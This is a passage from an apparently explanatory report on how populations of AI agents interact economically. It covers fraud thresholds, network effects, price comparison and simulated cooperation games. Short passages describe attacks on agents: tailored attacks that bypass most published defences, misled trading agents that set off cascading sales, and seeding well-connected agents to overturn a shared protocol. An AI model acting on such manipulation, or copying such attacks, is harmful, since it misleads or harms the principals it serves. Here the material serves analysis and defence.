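If 1% of targets are exposed, the fraud is profitable only when the net gain from each exposed target (G) is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt (C). In general, it stops being profitable once the protected share of targets reaches 1 − C/(G + C). This has the same form as the herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, with (G + C)/C in place of R0. That ratio is the amount the fraudster takes from an exposed target divided by the cost of an attempt. If it is 5, the fraud stops being profitable at 80% coverage.

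Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), use this reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite weak security. It isn't worth collecting a fact about a million people if it would open only an occasional bank account. They argue that a fraudster who targets everyone faces the sum of all users' efforts, while someone attacking a single system can look for its weakest point.

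Loyal agents don't drive such fraud away for good. Suppose a successful fraud costs the victim 100, protection costs 10, and fraud is profitable when more than 20% of agents are unprotected. If fewer are unprotected, fraudsters stay away and some agents drop their protection. If more are, fraudsters return and agents buy protection again. In equilibrium, 20% of agents are unprotected and fraudsters approach each agent with 10% probability, so an unprotected agent's expected loss equals the cost of protection. Cheaper protection would make fraud rarer but wouldn't increase the share of agents who buy it.

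Fraudsters can also try to guess who is exposed. In one of Herley's examples, a fraudster can tell an exposed target from a protected one 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. When 10% of the population is exposed, it is profitable to approach 82% of the exposed targets. When only 1% is exposed, the share is 34% by Herley's formula, so the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24 while exposure falls by a factor of 10. Protection bought by others therefore still helps the exposed, but their risk declines gradually instead of vanishing at a threshold.

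AI may raise these thresholds by making attacks cheaper. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of users from attacks that require effort for each user. The second kind reaches far fewer people. If software takes over that effort and cuts the cost per attempt to a tenth, a fraud that used to become unprofitable at 80% coverage stays profitable until 98%. If attempts cost nothing, the fraud is profitable as long as anyone is exposed.

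### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The threshold formula treats each agent's protection as failing independently, but agents that share a model tend to fail together. Of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family. Using different models only partly solves this problem. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

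Suppose R0 is 5 and every agent has a filter that stops 90% of malicious messages. If each filter fails at random, each infected agent infects an average of 0.5 others, and every outbreak dies out. If all the filters miss the same 10% of messages, those messages spread as though nobody had a filter, while the rest are stopped. The average success rate is 90% in both cases, so anyone judging the filters also needs to know whether they fail on the same messages.

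Attackers also look for those failures. Wang and Saxena cite research in which attacks tailored to 12 published defences bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. A threshold calculated from tests with old attacks can therefore be far too low. Visible protection may also divert attackers to unprotected targets, as with cars known to carry Lojack. Heal and Kunreuther find that this diversion can make tipping easier, because each airline that starts screening raises the risk for those that haven't.

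Harm can spread even among agents that nobody has compromised. If a misled trading agent sells shares and the price drops, other agents may see the lower price and sell too, each for sound reasons. Wang and Saxena point out that detecting and isolating compromised agents can't stop this, because the agents that react are working correctly. Coverage figures for filters don't measure this kind of spread. The remedy has to act on what connects the agents, for example by pausing trade when prices fall sharply.

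The last difference can work in everyone's favour. People get vaccinated one at a time, but one developer can update millions of agents at once. With R0 = 5, a developer that runs 85% of the agents could pass the threshold with a single reliable update, even if nobody else acted. The developer's decision then matters more than the individual agents' decisions, unless their principals can opt out.

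Updating everyone is worthwhile mainly because a central update can be less of a burden on each agent than protecting itself. If r is 0.5, loyal agents choosing separately each bear an average burden of 0.5. Protecting all of them with the same burden per agent would end the infection, but the average would still be 0.5. If a central update cuts the burden of protection to 0.1 per agent, the average falls to 0.1. But a faulty update also reaches everyone. Herley recounts that in 2010, McAfee's antivirus program wrongly flagged something harmless as a threat and made millions of PCs restart endlessly.

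## Check for network effects, market spillovers and crowding

A network effect is a change in the value of using something as more people use it. A telephone becomes more valuable as others get one because there are more people to call, while a vaccine becomes less valuable to the next person once many others have it. Loyal agents can also affect strangers by changing the prices sellers set or by competing for someone's limited attention.

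*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models competition between products with network effects. Some of these effects are indirect. For example, companies write more software for a type of computer when more people own it. In the model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth to the buyer if nobody else used it, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users. Buyers choose before they know the network's size. In equilibrium their expectations come true, but there can be several equilibria, each with different expectations.

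### Joining a shared protocol

Suppose the agents of 100 firms could trade through a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging offers and payments. Joining costs a firm 5 a year and is worth 2 + 6x, where x is the share of the other firms that join. A loyal agent joins if

2 + 6x ≥ 5, or x ≥ 1/2.

If all the firms join, each gets 8 in return for 5, so no agent has a reason to leave. If none join, a firm that joined alone would get only 2 for its 5, so no agent has a reason to start. Both outcomes are therefore stable. The critical mass is half the firms. Once more than half have joined, the rest follow without persuasion.

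A firm that stays out gets nothing from the protocol, so nobody free-rides. But each new member makes the protocol more valuable to the existing ones. When 40% of firms have joined, the next would gain 4.4 and the existing members would gain 2.4 between them. Its agent declines because 4.4 is less than the cost of joining, although the total gain of 6.8 is more. When only 10% have joined, another member adds just 3.2 in total, which is less than the cost. Assessing firms one at a time would therefore lead to advising the early ones against joining, even though the group would be 300 better off if every firm joined. Assessments of network effects need to compare whole outcomes as well as single decisions.

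The problem disappears if the protocol is useful enough to each firm even when no others join. If its stand-alone value were 5 instead of 2, no agent could lose by joining, and any agent that expected even one other member would gain. Sometimes only some firms need to value it that highly. Suppose stand-alone values are spread evenly from 0 to 6. Firms with values above 5, a sixth of the total, join first, which makes membership worth 1 more to everyone else. Firms with values between 4 and 5 then join, and so on until all have joined. If the values ran only from 0 to 4, no firm would join first.

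When both outcomes are possible, agents may settle on the safer one. Suppose joining costs 6. Every firm is still 2 better off if all adopt than if none do, so universal adoption is payoff-dominant in the terms of *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026). But staying out is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when the other party is equally likely to join or stay out, because joining would then be worth 5 on average and cost 6. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) finds that agents that gradually become more rational converge on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Such agents would all stay out at a cost of 6 and all join at a cost of 4.

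### Why the best standard may lose

Suppose a rival protocol also costs 5 a year but is worth 3 + 6x to its members. If every firm used it, each would gain 4 after costs instead of 3. But if all the others used the old protocol, a firm that switched alone would have a protocol worth 3 instead of 8, at the same cost. Its agent would switch only if it expected more than 42% of the other firms to do the same. Katz and Shapiro similarly conclude that if buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

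If members of the two protocols could trade with each other, each agent could pick the better protocol. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose such compatibility, even when it would increase the total benefit. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

Even two equal firms can want too little compatibility. In one case of the model, production is free and each firm can charge 10 + y/2 − z, where y is the size of its network and z is the two firms' total sales.

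| | Sales per firm | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible products | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Compatible products | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Compatibility creates a benefit of 36, but the firms receive only 18. If compatibility cost them 25 in total, they would refuse it, even though everyone together would gain 11. Katz and Shapiro prove that when the costs of compatibility are fixed, any move to full compatibility that raises the industry's profit also benefits society. This isn't guaranteed for partial compatibility, because the firms involved can take sales from those left out.

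### When careful shoppers help everyone else

If the freelance designer's agent checks two shops before it buys her laptop, both shops have a reason to keep their prices down, which also benefits customers who never compare prices. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) explains when careful buyers help others this way and when they make others worse off.

The favourable case uses a model that Varian published in 1980. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 100 to every buyer. Some buyers compare both prices and take the lower one, while the rest pick a seller at random. Each seller is torn between a low price, which attracts the comparers, and a high price, which earns more from everyone else. In equilibrium, both vary their prices unpredictably. Solving the model gives these average prices:

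| Share of buyers who compare | Average price they pay | Average price the others pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 |
| 20% | 76 | 81 |
| 50% | 45 | 55 |
| 80% | 18 | 27 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 |

Adding sellers, by contrast, helps buyers who compare prices but hurts those who don't. If half the buyers compare, increasing the number of sellers to four lowers the average price they pay from 45 to 35 but raises the average for the other buyers from 55 to 65. Armstrong cites an experiment with human sellers and computer buyers whose results matched the model's predictions quite closely.

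Buyers free-ride on each other's comparisons. If comparing costs 5, about 95% of buyers do it, because at that point it saves each of them only about 5. One more comparer would reduce buyers' total spending by 100, but she would keep only about 5 of that. Going without her comparison is a loss if only buyers count. If sellers count equally, her comparison would cost 5 and create no overall benefit, because everyone buys the product anyway and the 100 comes out of sellers' profits.

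Buyers gain a lot when comparing prices becomes cheaper. If agents cut the cost of comparing from 5 to 1, the share of buyers who compare rises to 99.5%, and what each buyer spends, including any cost of comparing, falls from about 10 to 1.5. People without agents benefit as much as the rest. However, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody compares, because both sellers charge 100 and there is no better price to find.

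A price cap can push buyers into that equilibrium. With a comparison cost of 5 and a cap of 25, the possible savings become too small to justify comparing, and everyone pays 25 instead of about 10. Armstrong offers this as one explanation for why, during much of the period from 1979 to 1989, average US credit card interest rates were higher in states that capped them.

### When careful shoppers help nobody else, or do harm

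The benefit to other buyers depends on sellers charging everyone the same price. If a shop can charge one price on a comparison website and another at the till, it can compete for shoppers who compare prices and still charge the rest the full 100. A seller that can recognise agents could likewise offer them lower prices without lowering prices for anyone else.

Careful buyers can also raise the price for others. Suppose a product costs C to supply, and careless buyers end up paying an extra charge R that careful ones avoid, such as a penalty fee. Competition forces sellers to pass that income on through a lower headline price,

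P = C − (1 − σ)R,

where σ is the share of careful buyers. With C = 100, R = 30 and 40% of buyers careful, the headline price is 82 and careless buyers pay 112 in all. If agents raise the careful share to 90%, the two figures rise to 97 and 127. The average payment is 100 in both cases, so the people who gain from acquiring an agent do so at the expense of other buyers. Everyone pays 100 if all buyers avoid the charge or if none do.

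British banking had this kind of subsidy. Armstrong reports that in 2006, charges such as unauthorised overdraft fees brought in about 30% of current-account revenue. About three-quarters of customers paid none of these fees, while 1.4 million paid more than £500 each.

In another of Armstrong's models, each of two products has a 50% chance of suiting a given buyer, and is worth 100 to her if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If no buyer can tell in advance, the products look identical, and competition drives their prices to zero. Buyers then get 50 on average and sellers get nothing. If every buyer's agent can tell, many buyers want only one of the products, so sellers can charge more. Buyers then get 25 on average and sellers get 50, which raises the total from 50 to 75. Each buyer gains about 25 by using such an agent, whatever the others do, but when all buyers use one, their average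 surplus falls from 50 to 25.

| What the agents do | How sellers respond | Effect on other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the lowest price | One price for everyone | They pay less |
| Find the lowest price | Separate prices for agents and people | None |
| Avoid hidden charges | Raise the headline price | They pay more |
| Identify the product that suits the buyer | Compete less on price | They pay more |

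Recent work on AI shoppers also finds effects in both directions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that better-informed agents can intensify competition. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopping platform and AI assistants that suggest products from the whole market. Depending on which products the platform carries, the assistants can raise buyers' total surplus at the platform's expense, or benefit the platform and hurt buyers overall. In some cases the platform and buyers as a group both gain, but some buyers still lose, partly because prices on the platform rise. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), what one buyer learns by inspecting a product also informs later buyers. All three papers are theoretical, so they don't measure what people without agents pay in a real market.

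Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. In another of Armstrong's models, two sellers choose at random between two price formats, and they make a profit only because some buyers can't compare across formats. If every buyer's agent could compare them, that profit would disappear. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) examines this with language-model buyers in an artificial two-seller market, presenting equivalent fees in different ways and calculating the sellers' payoffs and the buyers' surplus. The sellers are mathematical models, so the study can't show how real firms would adapt their pricing to AI buyers.

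### When cheap messages crowd each other out

An agent can write a job application, a sales offer or a complaint for almost nothing, but someone still has to read it. Suppose 100 suppliers compete for an order that is worth 1,000 to the winner. The buyer can't judge the messages and answers one at random. If each supplier sends m messages at a cost of c each, one more message is worth sending until

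1,000 × 99m / (100m)² = c, which gives m = 9.9/c.

When a message costs 5, each supplier sends about two. When agents cut the cost to 0.1, each supplier sends 99. In both cases the suppliers spend about 990 in total and each has a 1% chance of winning, but the number of messages the buyer receives rises from about 200 to 9,900. A supplier that sent only two while the others sent 99 would have a 0.02% chance, so no agent can safely hold back. Each agent ignores the delay it causes others, as drivers do on a congested road.

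Messages can also stop carrying information when they become easy to write. Suppose 10 of 100 job seekers are a good match, and an interview is worth 8 units of effort to each of them and 3 to each of the others. If a tailored letter takes 5 units to write and secures an interview, only the good matches write one, and the employer knows whom to see. If an agent reduces the effort to 0.1 units, all 100 apply. An employer with time for ten interviews then has to choose at random and meets only one good match on average. The expected gain for each good match also falls, from 3 units to 0.7.

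Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, discuss both the benefits and the costs of cheap searching and messaging. Their claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents will cut search costs and direct demand to better products | Economic theory |
| Help with writing applications gets more people hired | Measured |
| Cheap applications flood employers and make it harder to pick the right person | Theory, with a study of job matching and press reports in support |
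| Firms will hide prices in more sophisticated ways to counter agents | Forecast, based on research into online shopping before AI agents |
| Lower search costs need not make prices converge | Observed after the arrival of the internet |

The hiring result measures the private gain from writing help, meaning the benefit to the people who get it. It doesn't show whether the extra hires displaced other applicants, or whether the advantage would last if everyone had the same help. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect of agents on welfare is still an open empirical question. Hadfield and Koh also leave open whether congestion could cancel the gains from easier search.

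Crowding depends on how the receiver chooses. If the buyer's own agent could read every message with little effort and identify the best offer, a supplier would gain nothing by sending the same message twice. Crowding is therefore worst in markets where senders have capable agents and receivers don't. The same imbalance can arise when agents run many negotiations at once or repeatedly request pages from a website.

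### Do language-model agents settle on shared conventions?

Choosing a protocol is easier if agents can converge on one without instructions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested for such convergence in groups of 24 agents running the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and was told to maximise its own points, but not that it belonged to a larger group.

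With three of the four models, the group settled on a single name within 15 rounds, while the group using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* argued that the models might just be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. The experimenters' *Reply* (2025) answered that they had deliberately chosen a well-established game, and pointed to group biases that individual agents hadn't shown at the start.

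One of those biases emerged among Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the names Q and M. Their first choices were almost evenly split, and after one mismatch they nearly always switched to the name their partner had used. After two mismatches, 85% chose M following one history, but only 45% chose Q following its mirror image. This imbalance led groups towards M. Someone who tested a single agent without any history would have found no preference.

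Larger populations don't always agree. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using choice rules extracted from four models. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement. The other two, both with Llama 3.1, stayed split when any agent could meet any other. For one of them, giving each agent only four fixed partners produced agreement every time. Such sparse networks usually slowed agreement, by a factor of up to 12, and in two cases they changed which word the agents agreed on.

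A small group of agents can overturn an established name by always using a different one. If the two names are equally good, a calculating agent would switch only when it expected more than half its partners to use the new one. In the experiments of Flint Ashery and colleagues, the critical mass, or share of agents needed to overturn a name, ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate the critical mass for seven of twelve models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that the critical mass also varies with population size, but levels off in large populations.

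The critical mass also depends on the dissenters' position in the network. In the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median critical mass was 3% when the dissenters had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest. A firm that wants to replace a poor protocol could therefore start with the best-connected agents, though an attacker could use the same method to replace a good protocol.

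We can learn little from these experiments about whether agents choose good conventions, because every name earned the same points. Outsiders might still care which name the agents settle on, because Passaro and colleagues used word pairs such as "she" and "he", taken from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues' lowest-effort game comes closer to testing whether agents choose well, because one equilibrium was best for all the players. The models usually came close to it, but that study also used a single model in each group. Lee, Bu and colleagues point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that the agents in the naming experiments were also essentially identical. Firms choosing a protocol will often use different models and may each prefer a different standard, so these results could overstate how easily their agents would agree.

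## Test the forecast with simulated agents

The forecasts so far assume that a loyal agent works out what is best for its principal and then does it. A language model may instead contribute out of habit, misjudge the future or copy the other agents. A judge can check for this before deployment by having the intended models play a game with similar costs and benefits.

### How to build a useful test

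Each agent first needs a principal. Many published games give agents rules and payoffs but no goal, so each model has to infer whether to serve itself or the group. In the three-player public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), agents instructed to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time, while some agents instructed to cooperate were still contributing late in the game.

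When testing a loyal agent, it is better to instruct the model to "keep this firm's total costs, including losses from attacks, as low as possible over the next two years" than to "be selfish". The longer instruction specifies the principal's goal and time horizon, and leaves the model to work out whether contributing serves that goal.

The test should also change one thing at a time, which is hard in the standard public goods game. Each contributed token returns k/n to its owner, so enlarging the group lowers that return, and raising k increases both the owner's return and everyone else's gain.

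The 2025 experiment by Huynh and colleagues used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 in groups of three. As the multiplier rose from lowest to highest, a contributor's loss per token fell from 0.63 to 0.03, and the group's gain per token rose from 0.1 to 1.9. Agents contributed more at higher multipliers, although contributing nothing is the equilibrium at all three. They may have responded to the smaller private loss or to the larger common gain.

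A judge can avoid this problem by setting the contributor's return and the others' return separately, as in the 100-firm example. In the design below, each token costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 2.

| Version | Agents | Return to the contributor | Return to all the others together | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Larger group | 64 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
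| Lower private share | 4 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 1.6% |
| Both changes | 64 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 1.6% |
| No conflict | 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% |

Comparing the baseline with the larger group isolates the effect of size, and comparing it with the lower private share isolates the effect of incentives. An experimenter who enlarges a standard game with a multiplier of 2 from four players to 64 makes both changes at once. Kumar and colleagues' public goods prompts have a milder form of this problem. They use a multiplier of 2 for groups of five and of eight, so a token returns 0.4 to its owner in the smaller group and 0.25 in the larger. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) varies the return directly, using 0.4 in its main simulations and repeating some of them at 0.5 and 0.8 to check that its other findings still hold.

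The result also depends on whether the agents know when the game will end. If they do, a loyal agent gets nothing in return for contributing in the last round. If all the agents expect each other to refuse in that round, they have no reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a fixed end, a selfish agent may keep contributing for the same reason that the two cars take turns.

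In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 models in groups of four, where each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player. If everyone contributes, each player earns 1.6 per token each round. An agent that keeps its tokens earns 2.2 per token for one round, then 1 per round if the others stop contributing for good. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 50%.

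The models did contribute more when the game had no fixed end. However, they didn't cut their contributions in an announced last round, so they probably weren't reasoning backwards from the end. Teo also cites Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models in 38 games, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round. A judge should therefore test the model that will be deployed with both kinds of ending. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) has a suitable design, which combines each of its other conditions with both a certain and an uncertain ending.

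At least one version of the game should have no conflict between private and common interest. If an agent contributes even when doing so helps nobody, its contributions in other versions are weak evidence that it weighs gains and losses. An agent that refuses even when contributing would benefit its principal is failing that principal.

Finally, the judge should calculate each version's total benefit in equilibrium and at the social optimum. Without these reference points, the judge could easily mistake a failure for partial success.

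### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They requested selfish strategies half the time and collective ones the other half, sometimes using similar words such as "self-interested" or "altruistic". This produced 9,216 strategies. The code plays every round without consulting the model again, so large groups take little compute to run. A developer can also read a strategy before using it.

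The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. They saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and couldn't communicate.

- **Public goods:** contributing costs 1, and the group shares twice the total equally.
- **Threshold:** contributing costs 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- **Common resource:** each agent takes either a modest or a double harvest from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes a double harvest from a full stock, nothing is left.

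Willis and colleagues first mixed selfish and collective strategies from the same model. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT agents collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because their selfish strategies more often began by contributing. Contributing early can still be loyal to an agent's own principal, since it can persuade others to contribute.

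In the threshold game, agents with collective strategies contributed too much, and groups did best when only about half their members had such strategies. In the common resource game, groups of 64 Gemini agents achieved only 50% of the possible welfare even when every agent had a collective strategy.

The researchers then let users copy each other. Each of 512 users chose a model and an attitude, and their agent played in groups of either 4 or 64. Users then compared their results with those of a randomly chosen user, and were more likely to copy that user's choices if that user had done better. The table shows the average outcome after 2,000 such cycles. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total the game allows to 100% for the highest. The figures for universal refusal follow from the payoffs.

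| | Public goods | Threshold | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Welfare if nobody ever cooperates, groups of 4 | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Welfare if nobody ever cooperates, groups of 64 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Users with collective agents, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with collective agents, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

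The 23% in the threshold game is slightly lower than the agents would have scored if none of them had ever contributed. Universal refusal scores above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when contributors fall one short of the threshold and waste their money. In groups of 4, by contrast, the agents did far better than universal refusal in all three games.

The multiplier in the public goods game stays at 2, so the private return on each unit contributed falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64. Because group size and private return change together, we can't conclude that size alone caused the collapse.

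The other two games have the same problem. In the threshold game, if each of the other agents contributes with 50% probability, one agent's contribution has a 38% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of 4 and a 10% chance in a group of 64. In the common resource game, an agent that takes one double harvest while everyone else holds back gains 2 immediately. Its later harvests then shrink by a total of about 0.7 in the group of 4, but only about 0.03 in the group of 64.

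The fall from 65% to 4% is therefore relevant to a benefit that is split into smaller shares as the group grows. It is a poor guide to the security upgrade, which is worth 2 to its buyer no matter how many other firms there are.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some of them consisted entirely of collective agents by chance. If half the users had such agents, 1 in 16 groups of four would be made up only of them, while this would practically never happen in a group of 64. The successful groups would then attract imitators. But the results hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per cycle instead of 4, which should have made lucky draws less important. The difference in private loss may explain more, since an agent that contributes loses a net 0.5 per round in the smaller public goods game and 0.97 in the larger one.

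The experiment also assumes that users learn how well other people's agents perform and can switch freely. Brand loyalty or the trouble of changing products could slow the process. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where competition pushes users but don't predict how fast any real population would get there.

### A reserve that self-interest could have preserved

In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource they shared. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines when such failures begin and whether selfish agents could have avoided them.

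In the simulation, four agents each manage electricity for a user who generates power by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Each has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together they need another 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They also warn that heavy withdrawals will reduce future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but they don't tell it to protect the reserve or help the others.

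The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled. They ran each condition ten times, and each run had four copies of the same model and lasted 24 rounds. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, as a percentage of the half-full level. The last two columns show the researchers' calculations for agents that care only about their own supply. Far-sighted agents give each round 95% of the weight of the round before, and short-sighted agents give it 90%.

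| Fastest refill per round, with demand at 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish and far-sighted | Selfish and short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 0% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 0% | 58% |

The first row has no conflict, and all three models pass. They preserve the reserve as long as demand doesn't exceed the fastest refill, and drain it when demand is higher. In the last condition, 29 of the 30 runs left it almost empty.

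The agents could have saved the reserve with small cuts. At a refill of 9.17 kWh, they were short by a total of 1.83 kWh a night. Each could have covered its share by switching off about half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 kWh its user could do without. Once the reserve was empty, each agent was short by 2.75 kWh every night and had to cut its user's consumption or buy expensive power from the grid. At least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

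Far-sighted selfish agents would have preserved the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain this failure. The agents behaved as though they were short-sighted, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note could result from poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate. When they raised the models' reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, so poor planning was probably part of its problem. The other two models didn't improve.

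The far-sighted benchmark is limited because it is an approximate equilibrium among agents that follow a fixed rule indefinitely, while the models played a run of unknown length and could change their behaviour every round. The comparison still helps in choosing a remedy. Unlike an agent that refuses to contribute in a one-round public goods game, which serves its principal well, an agent that empties the reserve is failing its principal, who would benefit from a better planner.

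### Agents that contribute whatever the stakes

Some models cooperate even when it does no good. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). If everyone contributes 20, each keeps 20 for certain. Reaching the target is therefore best for the group only when p is above 1/2, and when p is 0 every contribution is wasted. When p is above 1/2, equal contributions are also an equilibrium, because a player who withheld her 20 would make the group miss the target. But contributing nothing is an equilibrium too whenever p is below 1, because each player can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed.

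Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. An agent that pays an equal share then wastes half of its principal's money.

The original instructions called the pool a "climate account" and hinted at an equal split, but the pattern remained when the researchers used neutral wording. Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the wasteful contributions. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and paid the equal share when it was high.

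When asked separately, several models correctly identified whether contributing or refusing would earn more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed. A judge therefore can't replace a simulation by asking a model what a rational agent would do.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, and if they always give 4, they reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, and no model did so. A test in which a model plays only with copies of itself would miss this weakness, because habitual contributors look the same as careful ones until conditions change.

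Mixed groups can fail by a narrow margin. If five agents have paid 20 each and the sixth stops after 18, the pool holds 118 and everyone's savings are at risk. In the experiments, when the other players each paid exactly an equal share, one agent that withheld its last contribution often caused the group to fail. Groups that had paid more than they needed could absorb the shortfall.

The researchers then calculated which models would spread if users copied whichever agents earned more. When the population was a single group of six, the model that spread was the one that contributed least. In a population of 30, divided at random into groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its equal share did best at moderate and high risk.

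The reason is that the agent contributing least always does better than the others in its group, even when it makes the whole group worse off. Suppose p is 0.9 and five agents pay 20 while one pays nothing. The group misses its target, so on average the free rider keeps 4 and the others keep 2 each. The free rider looks successful if these six are the whole population, but in a larger population users can also see groups where everyone paid and kept 20.

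A larger population helped here. This is compatible with the experiments of Willis and colleagues, in which larger groups did badly, because the groups in this game always had six members. A judge who simulates imitation should choose group size and population size separately.

### Do better reasoners free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* raised the possibility in 2025 that models trained to reason step by step are worse at cooperating. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without that option. In the standard model, the equilibrium contribution is 0, while the group does best if everyone contributes all 20 tokens.

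| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, the last five in the table, all contributed less than the other models. Within the o3-mini family, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. People in the experiment that this one imitates contributed 18.3.

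The agents in this study had no principal, and the researchers deliberately gave them no goal, so the results show what goal each model adopted by default. In its explanations, o1-mini refers to maximising its own payoff, while Llama mentions both its own earnings and the project's. Llama's generous contributions are therefore not evidence that it would contribute on behalf of a firm that had told it to cut costs.

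The agents' choice of group also changed their incentives, because members shared the proceeds only within their group. Each token an agent contributed returned 0.23 to that agent in a group of all seven and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent on its own got back 1.6 per token, so it faced no dilemma.

These models are now old, and newer tests don't show a consistent effect of size or reasoning. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* measured contributions in the last round of a public goods game. Agents using the two smaller Qwen3 models contributed everything they had, while those using the 14-billion-parameter model contributed half and those using the 32-billion-parameter model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose from 48% with the 7-billion-parameter model to 79% with the 14-billion-parameter model. In the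 energy simulation, extra reasoning helped one model and made little difference to two others. A judge should therefore rerun the test after changing the model or its reasoning setting.

### What agents can see of each other

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* tested whether agents cooperate more when they can watch each other, using six games with ten agents. At first, each agent saw only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past actions, until every agent could see all the others' actions.

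| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
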